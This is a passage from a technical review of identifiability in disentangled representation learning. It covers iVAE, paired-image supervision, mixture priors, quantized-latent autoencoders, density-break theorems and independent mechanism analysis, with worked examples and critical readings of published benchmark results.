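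Suppose there are two segments and two independent Gaussian latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with mean zero. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives $w_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2 = (z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Variances of $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Covariance of $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 0 | −1.5 |
| Correlation of $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 0 | −0.6 |

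In segment A the rotation makes no difference. In segment B it creates a correlation of magnitude 0.6, with a sign that depends on the direction of the axes. A factorised prior cannot represent this correlation, so even the best one for the rotated latents misses the true distribution in segment B by $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.36)$, or 0.22 nats per input. For a rotation by $\alpha$, the covariance in segment B is $-1.5\sin 2\alpha$, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the latents or flips their signs.

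### What the theorem requires

The theorem covers nonlinear mixtures as well as rotations. Khemakhem and colleagues write the prior for each latent as an exponential family,

$$p(z_i|u) \propto Q_i(z_i)\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big),$$

where the functions $T_{ij}$ are fixed and only the parameters $\lambda_{ij}$ depend on $u$. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has $k=2$, with $T = (z, z^2)$. If its mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, then $k=1$ and $T = z^2$.

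The data must really come from a model of this form, with $x = f(z)$ plus independent noise. The decoder function $f$ must be injective, meaning that different latents never give the same noise-free output. For $n$ latents there must also be $nk+1$ values of $u$ for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\;\dots,\;\lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\big)$$

is invertible. The remaining conditions are technical ones on the noise and on the functions $T_{ij}$, and Gaussian noise and Gaussian priors satisfy them.

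The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$. After removing the noise, it equates their log densities and subtracts the equation for $u_0$ from the others. Everything that depends on $x$ alone cancels, including the term for how the decoder stretches space. What remains is

$$L^\top T\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) = \tilde L^\top \tilde T\big(\tilde f^{-1}(x)\big) + b,$$

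with tildes marking the second model. Multiplying by the inverse of $L^\top$ shows that the functions $T$ of the two models' latents differ only by a linear map and a constant.

Given some smoothness, two further theorems remove most of the linear ambiguity, so that each learned latent is a function of a single true latent. They apply if $k$ is at least 2, or if $k=1$ and $T$ is not monotonic. Changing variances are enough because $z^2$ is not monotonic, and in that case only the order, sign and scale of the latents remain ambiguous.

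For two latents with changing variances, the theorem requires three segments, so the two-segment example shows only that the prior rules out rotations. The parameter of a zero-mean Gaussian is $\lambda = -1/(2\sigma^2)$, and going from A to B changes the two parameters by (0.375, 0). A third segment with variances 1 and 4 would add (0, 0.375) and make $L$ invertible. If the third segment instead had variances 9 and 1, $L$ would not be invertible, because the second latent would still have the same distribution in every segment.

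Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the linear ambiguity remains if the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, because the rotated latents are still independent Gaussians in every segment, with rotated means. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes iVAE with the prior $\mathcal N(\mu_a, I)$, whose mean depends on the observed variable $a$ but whose covariance is fixed, so this version cannot determine the axes.

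### How well iVAE recovers the latents

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on synthetic data with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, mixing the latents with a neural network. They matched each learned latent to a true one and averaged the correlations. With five latents, iVAE's average correlation was above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover the latents. The ordinary VAE had the same architecture apart from the conditional prior, so comparing it with iVAE isolates the effect of conditioning the prior on the segment. They drew the variances at random for each segment and latent, which practically ensures that $L$ is invertible, so the experiment confirms the theorem only where its conditions hold.

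iVAE keeps the KL weight at one, so it does not deliberately trade reconstruction for separation as β-VAE does. With unlimited data the true parameters minimise the loss, provided that the encoder can represent the exact distribution of latents given $x$ and $u$. The usual Gaussian encoder with uncorrelated noise generally cannot do so when the decoder is nonlinear. The published version of the paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

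### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of images can replace the variable $u$. Suppose two images each show a white square of the same size, but in different positions. The position latent differs between them and the size latent does not, whereas the left and right edges both differ. Knowing that exactly one factor changed therefore rules out the edges as latents.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed which guarantees follow from labels for some factors, from pairs that match in a given factor, and from pairs ranked by a factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, which introduced Ada-GVAE, needs less annotation because its theorem requires only the number $k$ of factors that differ within each pair, not which ones. If the factors are independent and continuous, and the decoder is smooth with a smooth inverse,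 any model that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each.

The theorem also requires each factor to have some chance of being the only one shared within both of two randomly drawn pairs. If the members of each pair differ in $k$ of $d$ factors, at least $d-2k$ factors are shared within both pairs. Shapes3D has six factors, so when pairs differ in one factor, at least four are always shared within both, and the condition fails. Meeting it would require $k$ to be at least three. An argument that combines more than two pairs could probably relax this, but the theorem as stated does not cover pairs that differ in very few of many factors.

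Ada-GVAE does not assume that $k$ is known. For each latent, it computes the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the encoder's distributions for the two images. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence and averages the two distributions for every latent below it. The rest of the loss is that of a β-VAE, applied to both images. The paper says the rule always finds the correct $k$ when the encoder is disentangled, but the changes must also be of similar size. If the divergences are 4, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2, and the rule treats the second latent as shared although it changed. Averaging then removes a real difference between the images, which makes the reconstruction worse.

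The study trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including one with images of a real robot, and reports that training on pairs reliably produced disentangled latents without labels for model selection. In a test in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026), however, Ada-GVAE reached decent disentanglement but did not identify the latent factors, and neither did β-VAE.

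### Mixture priors

A mixture prior draws each latent vector from one of several clusters. The cluster label plays a role like that of $u$ but is unobserved. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves that such models can be identifiable from $x$ alone when the networks use ReLU or leaky-ReLU units, which make the decoder piecewise affine. The weakest in its hierarchy of results identifies the latents up to an affine map.

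An affine map can turn position and size into the left and right edges, so this result does not separate position from size. If the true factors are also independent, and at most one is Gaussian, linear ICA can separate them. In the two-segment example without segment labels, $z_1$ is a mixture of Gaussians with variances 4 and 1. This mixture is not Gaussian, so ICA could find the axes.

The restriction on the decoder avoids the impossibility theorem, but it may be a weak safeguard against entangled latents. ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function, including a decoder for entangled latents. Such a model would fit slightly worse than the true one, and with limited data the difference could be too small to detect.

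*A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Patil et al., 2026) builds a method called Bayes-QLAE on these results. Each latent has its own mixture, independent of the others. A Dirichlet process, which is a prior over mixtures with infinitely many components, lets the number of components in use grow with the data. Training starts with one component and adds another only when doing so clearly improves the fit. The identifiability guarantee again depends on independent factors and a weakly injective, piecewise-affine decoder.

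The scores below are averages over five seeds and come from a summary of *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Learning Disentangled Representations* on the website Paper Notes. Tripod is a competing method that restricts latents to discrete values.

| Dataset and method | Modularity | Compactness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Shapes3D, β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
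| Shapes3D, Tripod | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Shapes3D, Bayes-QLAE | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| MPI3D, β-TCVAE | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| MPI3D, Tripod | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| MPI3D, Bayes-QLAE | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Patil et al. claim that their method consistently outperforms strong baselines. It beats the two VAEs on modularity and compactness, but its lead over Tripod is at most 0.03, and Tripod has higher explicitness on both datasets. A modularity of 0.60 on MPI3D is far below what an identifiability theorem guarantees, so either the dataset violates the assumptions or training does not reach the optimum. The method has no extra penalty weight to balance against reconstruction, but its lower explicitness suggests that its factors are slightly harder to read out than Tripod's.

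### Contrastive supervision

*XFACTORS* (Myara, Bourriez and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for a chosen set of factors. Its VAE has one block of latents for each chosen factor and a residual block for everything else. Within each factor's block, a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, pulls together the latents of images that share that factor's value and pushes apart the latents of images whose values differ. A KL term keeps the blocks roughly Gaussian.

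If the colour block also encoded shape, two red objects of different shapes would lie further apart, and the contrastive loss would rise. The labels therefore determine which block holds which factor, which an independence penalty cannot do. The residual block can still store colour as well, although the KL term penalises this duplication. The labels also don't fix the axes inside a block, because rotating them leaves the distances between latents unchanged. The method thus gives control over named factors, which is weaker than identifying every latent.

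On Kim and Mnih's metric, Myara and colleagues' method scores 1.0 on Shapes3D, 0.952 on dSprites, 0.948 on Cars3D and 0.532 on CelebA, according to the benchmark site Wizwand. The first three scores are higher than those Xiao and Wang obtained with β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, but the margin on Cars3D is small and those methods used no labels. The low score on CelebA, the only set of natural photographs, suggests that labels help much less when the factors are not cleanly separable. The metric does not measure reconstruction quality, which the contrastive term may reduce.

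### Does real data vary in the required way?

Khemakhem and colleagues argue that iVAE's condition on $u$ is mild because parameters drawn independently at random satisfy it with probability one, but real data can come close to violating it. If the first variance in segment B were 1.1 instead of 4, the 45-degree rotation would create a correlation of only 0.05 and a misfit of 0.0011 nats, about 200 times smaller than before. The prior would still favour the correct axes, but training noise could easily hide the difference. If both variances rose from 1 to 4 together, the rotated axes would fit as well as the correct ones.

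One can partly check the condition after training. The proof implies that if the true $L$ is invertible, a model that fits perfectly also has an invertible matrix $\tilde L$, so a singular $\tilde L$ would be a warning. But estimation noise will nearly always make $\tilde L$ invertible, so comparing the latents from several seeds is a more useful test.

Independence given $u$ is harder to defend. Height and foot length, for example, are correlated even among people of the same age, so a prior conditioned on age would still penalise the true factors. The pair methods have a similar weakness, because two video frames may differ slightly in every factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* acknowledges that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

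When the true factors are unknown, researchers can only judge whether the results are plausible. Khemakhem and colleagues applied iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus and compared the inferred causal connections with anatomy. Two of the inferred connections were anatomically impossible, and they explained these as indirect effects.

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) correct biased reports of disaster losses using a VAE whose prior depends on observed local conditions. The VAE learns "content" latents, which determine the true loss, from proxies such as sensor readings that do not depend on how officials report losses. All six assumptions they list hold in their synthetic data, but they mark only the one about the proxies as fully satisfied in the real disaster data.

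Even the synthetic data do not meet iVAE's conditions for separating the content latents. Only the means of these latents change with the environment, which is the exception that leaves a linear ambiguity. Every proxy is a multiple of the same true outcome plus noise, and that outcome depends on a single weighted sum of the latents, so the map from latents to proxies is not injective when there are two or more content latents. The estimate of reporting bias may still be sound, because it compares places with similar content latents and requires only that their expected true outcomes match. Those expected outcomes depend only on the weighted sum.

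## Latent quantization

Conditional priors, paired images and labels all add information beyond the images. Hsu and colleagues instead restrict the values that each latent can take. Their quantized-latent autoencoder, or QLAE, rounds every latent to one of ten learned numbers. It also uses strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training. It has no prior, no KL term and no noise in the latents.

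### Rounding and its gradient

For each latent $j$ the encoder outputs a continuous number $c_j$. The latent has its own codebook $V_j$, a list of ten numbers, and the decoder receives the nearest one:

$$z_j = \arg\min_{v \in V_j} |c_j - v|.$$

The codebook values start evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5, so an encoder output of 0.25 at first becomes 0.278.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradients would never reach the encoder. QLAE therefore uses a straight-through gradient. It rounds when computing the output but treats the slope of rounding as one when computing gradients. If a slightly larger $z_j$ would improve the reconstruction, training raises $c_j$. Once $c_j$ passes the midpoint between two codebook values, $z_j$ jumps to the higher one.

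This shortcut bypasses the codebook, which therefore needs a loss term of its own. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L(x) = -\log p(x|z) + 0.01\,\|\mathrm{sg}(c)-z\|^2 + 0.01\,\|c-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation holds constant. The second term pulls the codebook values towards the encoder's outputs, and the third pulls the outputs towards the codebook values. Weight decay acts on the encoder and decoder but not on the codebook. Hsu and colleagues tried strengths from 0.001 to 1. At the top of that range, with their learning rate of 0.001, each update shrinks every weight by 0.1%.

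### What the grid rules out

Ten latents with ten values each can form $10^{10}$ codes, a capacity of $10\log_2 10$, or about 33 bits. On Shapes3D, QLAE's twelve latents can hold 40 bits, and telling apart all 480,000 images takes only 19, so the total capacity is not a tight limit. The limit on each single latent is tighter, at 3.3 bits. The horizontal position of the robot arm in MPI3D has 40 possible values, or 5.3 bits, so encoding it takes at least two latents.

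Suppose the white square's position $p$ and size $r$ each take ten equally spaced values with the same spacing. Two ten-valued latents can store them exactly. The right edge, $p+r$, takes 19 values, so one latent cannot store it. The grid therefore excludes the 45-degree rotation that a penalty on dependence cannot exclude. The exclusion is weaker when there are more latents than factors, because an edge could occupy two latents.

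The grid does not exclude scrambled codes. One could number the 100 possible squares from 00 to 99 in any order and store one digit in each latent. As with Dai and Wipf's four faces, these latents are independent if all the squares are equally common, and a flexible decoder can redraw every square. Hsu and colleagues rely on weight decay to discourage such codes. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from an organised grid to the images is close to the true one. A decoder for scrambled digits has to memorise 100 separate pictures, which should be hard with small weights. No theorem supports the conjecture, and Hsu and colleagues write that they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

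QLAE adapts vector quantization, an older technique that divides the encoder's output into parts and replaces each part with the nearest vector from a shared list. In the comparison with QLAE, this list has 512 vectors of 64 numbers each. The vectors have no natural order, and one vector can stand for a combination such as "large and red", so a part of the code need not keep one meaning. In QLAE, each codebook value belongs to a single latent. With ten latents of ten values each, changing one value changes a billion codes at once, which favours values that have the same effect in all of them.

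### Scores, reconstruction and ablations

Hsu and colleagues compared QLAE with β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE, an autoencoder with penalties modelled on biological limits on nerve-cell activity. All methods used the same decoder architecture and twice as many latents as factors. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | BioAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Shapes3D | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
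| Modularity, MPI3D | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Modularity, Falcor3D | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Modularity, Isaac3D | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Modularity, mean | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Explicitness, mean | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Compactness, mean | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

QLAE clearly leads in modularity on three datasets and ties with β-VAE on Falcor3D. Its compactness is lower than the two VAEs' because it often spreads one factor over several latents. Its scores also vary little between seeds. On Shapes3D, the 95% confidence interval for modularity is ±0.02, which implies a standard deviation of less than 0.02. This is encouraging, but two runs could both score 0.95 and still divide a factor among their latents differently.

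The paper claims this improvement comes "without compromising data reconstruction", which holds on three of the four datasets. The next table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An increase of three decibels means the squared error is about half as large.

| Dataset | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | BioAE | QLAE | QLAE without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 35.1 | 34.6 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
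| MPI3D | 38.4 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| Falcor3D | 29.0 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Isaac3D | 39.8 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 40.9 |

On Shapes3D, where QLAE's modularity is highest, its squared reconstruction error is about 1.7 times that of β-VAE. Weight decay accounts for the higher error, since QLAE without weight decay reconstructs best of all.

Weight decay and quantization both improve modularity. Without weight decay, QLAE's mean modularity falls from 0.76 to 0.63, and a plain autoencoder with weight decay but no quantization averages only 0.40. Sharing one codebook across all the latents gives 0.68, although on Shapes3D it does as well as separate codebooks. Vector quantization with weight decay averages 0.69 and beats QLAE on Falcor3D (0.74 against 0.71). The vector quantization scores are based only on which vector the encoder chose, while the decoder receives all 64 of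 the vector's numbers. Quantization also raised the mean modularity of InfoGAN, which trains a generator against a critic, from 0.50 to 0.63.

### How unsupervised is it?

QLAE's loss uses no labels, but its settings depend on them. Hsu and colleagues tuned the weight decay for each dataset, keeping the value with the best disentanglement score over two seeds, and then trained with five new seeds. Computing that score requires the true factors. The choice of how many latents to use also depends on knowing how many factors there are.

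The ranking is reasonably fair, because every method in the comparison had the same help from labels in tuning, and the new seeds prevent a lucky run from deciding the result. The absolute scores, however, show what QLAE can reach when labels are available for choosing the weight decay, so "unsupervised training with supervised model selection" would be a more accurate description. A poor choice can lower the scores substantially. On Shapes3D, modularity is 0.95 with the chosen weight decay and 0.69 without any. Locatello and colleagues found that settings chosen with labels on one dataset were little better than random ones on another.

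### Tripod

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines quantization with two penalties. It also replaces the learned codebooks with a fixed grid of twelve evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which makes the two codebook terms in the loss unnecessary.

One penalty is on total correlation. A deterministic encoder gives each image a single point instead of a distribution, so Tripod places a small Gaussian around each point in the batch and estimates the densities from those. The other penalty is on interaction between latents in the decoder. For one decoder output, let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivative with respect to latents $i$ and $j$, which measures how far the effect of latent $i$ depends on the value of latent $j$. With $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of latent $i$, the penalty is

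$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^2}.$$

For an output equal to $z_1^2$, with two latents of unit variance, only $H_{11}$ is nonzero, so the penalty is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same output is $(w_1-w_2)^2/2$. All four second derivatives then have magnitude 1, and the penalty is 0.5. The penalty can therefore distinguish the two sets of axes, provided that the output is curved. Using it also assumes that the true factors hardly interact, which is doubtful for pairs such as shape and position.

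An earlier version of this penalty, designed for generators with a fixed input distribution, used only the sum in the numerator, without the standard deviations. An autoencoder can reduce that sum without separating any factors, because doubling the scale of every latent divides it by 16. The ratio above does not change with scale. Tripod estimates the ratio by nudging the latents in random directions and running the decoder again, which makes each training step about 2.5 times slower.

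The ablations show how much each part contributes to modularity, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Without the dependence penalty | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Without the interaction penalty | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| With 144 values per latent | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
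| Earlier versions of all three parts | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QLAE, retrained | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Coarse quantization matters most. The drop with 144 values may slightly overstate its importance, because Hsu and colleagues kept the penalty strengths they had tuned for twelve. Adding the older penalties to quantization brought no gain over QLAE, so the combination needs the modifications to work.

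Tripod's lead over QLAE depends on which version of QLAE is compared. The retrained version averages 0.68, but the 2023 experiments reported 0.76, only slightly below Tripod. A stricter image-quality requirement may explain the difference. The Tripod experiments accepted only models above a threshold, which was 38 decibels on Shapes3D, while the 2023 QLAE reached 32.9 on that dataset. Tripod's compactness (0.59) and explicitness (0.90) are higher than those of either QLAE version. However, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best modularity for each run, so they again used labels for selection.

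### The factor-quantized VAE

In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) object to giving each latent its own short codebook. An object's shape may have four values and its orientation fifteen, so a codebook of ten numbers is too long for shape and too short for orientation. FactorQVAE uses a single codebook of 64 numbers for all the latents. For each latent, the model samples a number from the codebook, with higher probability for numbers nearer the encoder's output. A discriminator estimates the total-correlation penalty, as in FactorVAE.

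That penalty raises modularity from 0.69 to 0.84 on Shapes3D, from 0.51 to 0.68 on Isaac3D and from 0.31 to 0.33 on MPI3D. When Baykal and colleagues replaced the single numbers with vectors of 16 numbers on Shapes3D, reconstruction improved slightly but modularity fell from 0.84 to 0.51, which supports using scalars rather than vectors. Doubling the codebook to 128 numbers lowered modularity to 0.68, although they describe the model as robust to codebook size.

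FactorQVAE beats QLAE's modularity on all three datasets in these experiments, but QLAE's own scores differ greatly between papers:

| Modularity | QLAE, 2023 | QLAE, Tripod experiments | QLAE, FactorQVAE experiments | FactorQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The settings that Baykal and colleagues list for QLAE do not include weight decay, and its score of 0.71 is close to the 0.69 it scored without weight decay in 2023. They may therefore have compared their model with a version of QLAE that lacked one of its two essential parts. The ranking also depends on the metric. On Shapes3D, QLAE has the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.91 against 0.86). On MPI3D, FactorQVAE has the best DCI score (0.46), but its modularity is lower than that of β-VAE (0.39) and FactorVAE (0.40). Baykal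 and colleagues conclude that no method, including theirs, separates the factors of MPI3D acceptably.

### Breaks in the density

None of these models comes with a proof. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proves an identifiability result for quantized factors that requires neither independent factors nor labels. The result relies on breaks, which are places where the joint density of the factors jumps. A break at $z_i=\tau$ is *independent* if the density jumps there whatever values the other factors take.

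Suppose the square's position and size both run from 0 to 1. Their joint density is 1.6 when both are below 0.5 or both are above it, and 0.4 otherwise. The factors are correlated, with a total correlation of 0.19 nats, so a loss that penalises dependence would penalise them. But the density jumps along the entire lines where position is 0.5 and where size is 0.5, and these lines form a grid parallel to the axes.

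The theorem assumes that the map from factors to images is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that the factors are continuous and their possible values form one connected region. There must be finitely many breaks, all independent, with at least one for each factor. The grid they form may be incomplete, but it must contain a connected core called a backbone. Then any smooth map from images to latents that has a smooth inverse and aligns the breaks with the latent axes recovers each image's grid cell, up to the order and direction of the axes.

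The proof starts from the fact that a smooth invertible map multiplies the density by a continuous, nonzero factor, which can neither remove nor create a jump. The map can therefore bend the grid of jumps but cannot remove it. The result does not contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, whose construction replaces each latent by its percentile. That step has a kink wherever the density jumps, so the entangling map is not smooth.

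The trade-off is lower precision. In the example, the theorem guarantees only that we can recover whether position and size are each above or below 0.5. Within a cell, the latents may still mix the two factors. If a density has no breaks, as with Gaussian factors, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Cliff

Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned the theorem into a penalty called Cliff, which one can add to the loss of an autoencoder or a β-VAE. It rescales each latent to unit variance and estimates densities by placing a narrow Gaussian on each data point, which turns a jump into a steep slope, or cliff. The penalty has three parts:

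- For each latent, take the steepness of its density along its range, rescale it to a probability distribution, and minimise the entropy. This concentrates the slope in a few places.
- For each pair of latents, compute the same steepness profile for one latent at several fixed values of the other, and minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the profiles (a measure of how far several distributions differ). This encourages cliffs that stay in the same place.
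- Keep each latent's distribution close to uniform, so that the data do not collapse onto a few points.

The second part is essential because, in the example above, the first part detects only the ends of the range. The jumps cancel, so position and size are each uniform when taken separately. The density of position at a fixed size does jump at 0.5, but the divergence compares the heights of the jumps as well as their locations. At the true factors it would be about 0.12 nats here, compared with zero if the factors were independent. The theorem therefore allows more correlation than the loss does.

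Barin Pacela and colleagues ran three tests with ten seeds each. The first two used data with suitable breaks and measured the average correlation between learned and true factors. The third used the DCI disentanglement score. The main competing methods, IOSS and Karsten Roth's method, encourage latents whose values can occur in every combination.

| Test | Cliff | Competitor | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
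| Two synthetic factors | 94.1 ± 0.9 | IOSS, 91.6 ± 0.8 | None |
| Positions of two balls in images | 71.1 ± 3.0 | IOSS, 60.5 ± 5.6 | Additive decoder, 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| Shapes3D | 80.3 ± 2.6 | Roth's method, 70.6 ± 4.8 | β-VAE, 69.7 ± 3.5 |

Cliff leads in all three, but the evidence on Shapes3D is weaker than it looks. Its lead over Roth's method there is less than two standard errors. Barin Pacela and colleagues selected settings by the best seed's disentanglement score, and their initial search covered 450 combinations for Cliff, 18 for Roth's method and six for β-VAE, so Cliff had more chances to produce a good seed. The factors in Shapes3D are also independent, so it does not test whether Cliff tolerates correlation. Barin Pacela and colleagues did not compare Cliff with QLAE or Tripod, whose published DCI scores on Shapes3D (0.81 and 0.80) are about the same as Cliff's, though with different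 architectures.

The guarantee does not cover QLAE, Tripod or FactorQVAE. It applies to continuous factors, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that it is not meant for discrete factors, which are what the benchmarks contain. It also requires a smooth, invertible map from images to latents, and rounding is neither smooth nor invertible. Most importantly, the thresholds between cells must lie at the breaks in the density. QLAE's thresholds lie midway between codebook values that training adjusts to the encoder's outputs, Tripod's are fixed in advance, and no term in the three losses moves the thresholds to a break. Even Cliff meets the conditions only approximately, because a finite sample is not enough to distinguish a jump in the density from a steep slope.

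## Constraints on how latents change the output

Most bottleneck losses constrain the latents' values or distribution, but Tripod's interaction penalty constrains the decoder. In another line of work that also constrains the decoder, factors count as independent if they change the output in separate ways, even if they are correlated in the data. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet, but lengthening the feet in a picture changes it differently from raising the person's height. Independence in this sense is a property of the process that turns factors into data.

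### Orthogonal effects

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with several people talking in a room full of microphones. Each voice is a factor, and a speaker's position determines how the voice reaches the microphones. Speakers do not normally coordinate their positions, so their effects on the recordings should be unrelated.

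The decoder Jacobian expresses these effects mathematically. Its column $\partial f/\partial z_i$ lists how much each output changes when latent $i$ moves slightly. Independent mechanism analysis, or IMA, requires the columns to be orthogonal at every point:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \qquad\text{for } i \neq j.$$

Part of the justification is that two directions picked at random in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues measure departures from the condition with a penalty, which for any number of outputs is

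$$c_{\text{IMA}} = \sum_i \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right\| - \tfrac12\log\det\big(J^\top J\big),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. The first term is the log volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns, and the second is the log volume of the possibly slanted box that the columns actually form. The two are equal only if the columns are orthogonal. Reordering the latents or transforming each one separately does not change the penalty, so it ignores exactly the ambiguities that most researchers accept.

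The white square shows what the penalty can and cannot detect. The table shows how fast the pixels along each edge brighten (positive) or darken (negative) as one latent increases. It assumes that the edges are slightly blurred, so that derivatives exist, and ignores the corners.

| Latent | Right edge | Left edge | Top edge | Bottom edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position $p$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size $r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
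| Right edge $p+r$ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Left edge $p-r$ | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

The first two rows have an inner product of 1 − 1 = 0, so position and size have no penalty. The last two have an inner product of −½, so their penalty is $\tfrac12\ln(9/8)$, about 0.06 nats. IMA can therefore distinguish position and size from the two edges. No penalty on the latents' distribution can do this when the factors are Gaussian with equal variances.

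However, orthogonality does not rule out every mixture. The pair $p+\sqrt2\,r$ and $p-\sqrt2\,r$ also has orthogonal columns, because position and $\sqrt2\,r$ affect the image equally strongly. Ruling out such mixtures therefore requires a second condition.

Gresele and colleagues combined this constraint with statistical independence and proved that two standard recipes for false solutions usually violate it. The first, the Darmois construction, replaces the first output by its percentile, the second by its percentile given the first, and so on. This always produces independent latents, but the penalty is positive whenever any two outputs are dependent. The second, which Locatello and colleagues used in their impossibility theorem, transforms the factors into Gaussians, rotates them and transforms them back. If the true decoder preserves angles (a *conformal* map), the penalty is positive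 whenever the rotation moves the axis of at least one non-Gaussian factor so that it no longer lines up with any of the original axes.

Gresele and colleagues do not claim full identifiability, and they give a counterexample. A point in the plane can be described by its distance and direction from a centre, and these two latents have orthogonal effects on its horizontal and vertical coordinates. For a suitable distribution of distances, the coordinates are themselves independent Gaussians. Both descriptions then have statistically independent latents with orthogonal effects on the output.

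### Why VAE latents often align with factors

An ordinary VAE already contains a version of the IMA penalty, although nobody put it there on purpose. Let $c_j$ be the decoder's Jacobian column for latent $j$ and assume that the encoder's noise is small. Noise of variance $\sigma_j^2$ then adds about $\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2$ to the squared error. With a decoder variance of one, the part of the β-VAE loss that depends on the noise is

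$$\tfrac12\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\log\sigma_j^2.$$

At the best noise level, $\sigma_j^2 = \beta/\|c_j\|^2$, the loss reduces to $\beta\sum_j\log\|c_j\|$ plus a constant. Rotating the latents changes the lengths of the columns $c_j$ but not the volume they enclose, so it raises the loss by exactly $\beta\,c_{\text{IMA}}$ compared with orthogonal columns.

The effect is weaker with larger noise. In the linear example with variances 4 and 1.5, rotating the decoder by 45 degrees raised the loss by 0.12 nats at β = 1, while the small-noise formula gives 0.36. The formula gives a larger value because it leaves out the $\sigma_j^2$ in the KL term. Including it adds one to each squared column length and gives 0.12.

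Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) identified this mechanism in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* and traced it to the encoder's uncorrelated noise. An encoder with correlated noise could rotate its noise along with the latents without changing the loss.

Their worked example is a linear decoder with squared column lengths of 50 and 3. At a fixed total precision, the smallest possible error from noise is 24.5 in their units. After a 45-degree rotation the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error is 52.4. Unequal columns are better because the encoder can spend its precision on the latent that matters most. (The original columns are not quite orthogonal. Turning them by about five degrees would reduce the error to 23.2.)

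Rolínek and colleagues' theorem covers nonlinear decoders too, but only when every latent is either very precise or unused. It also optimises a separate rotation for each image, and a single network may be unable to produce all of these rotations. Patrik Reizinger and colleagues later proved a closer connection between the VAE loss and IMA for decoders with almost no noise.

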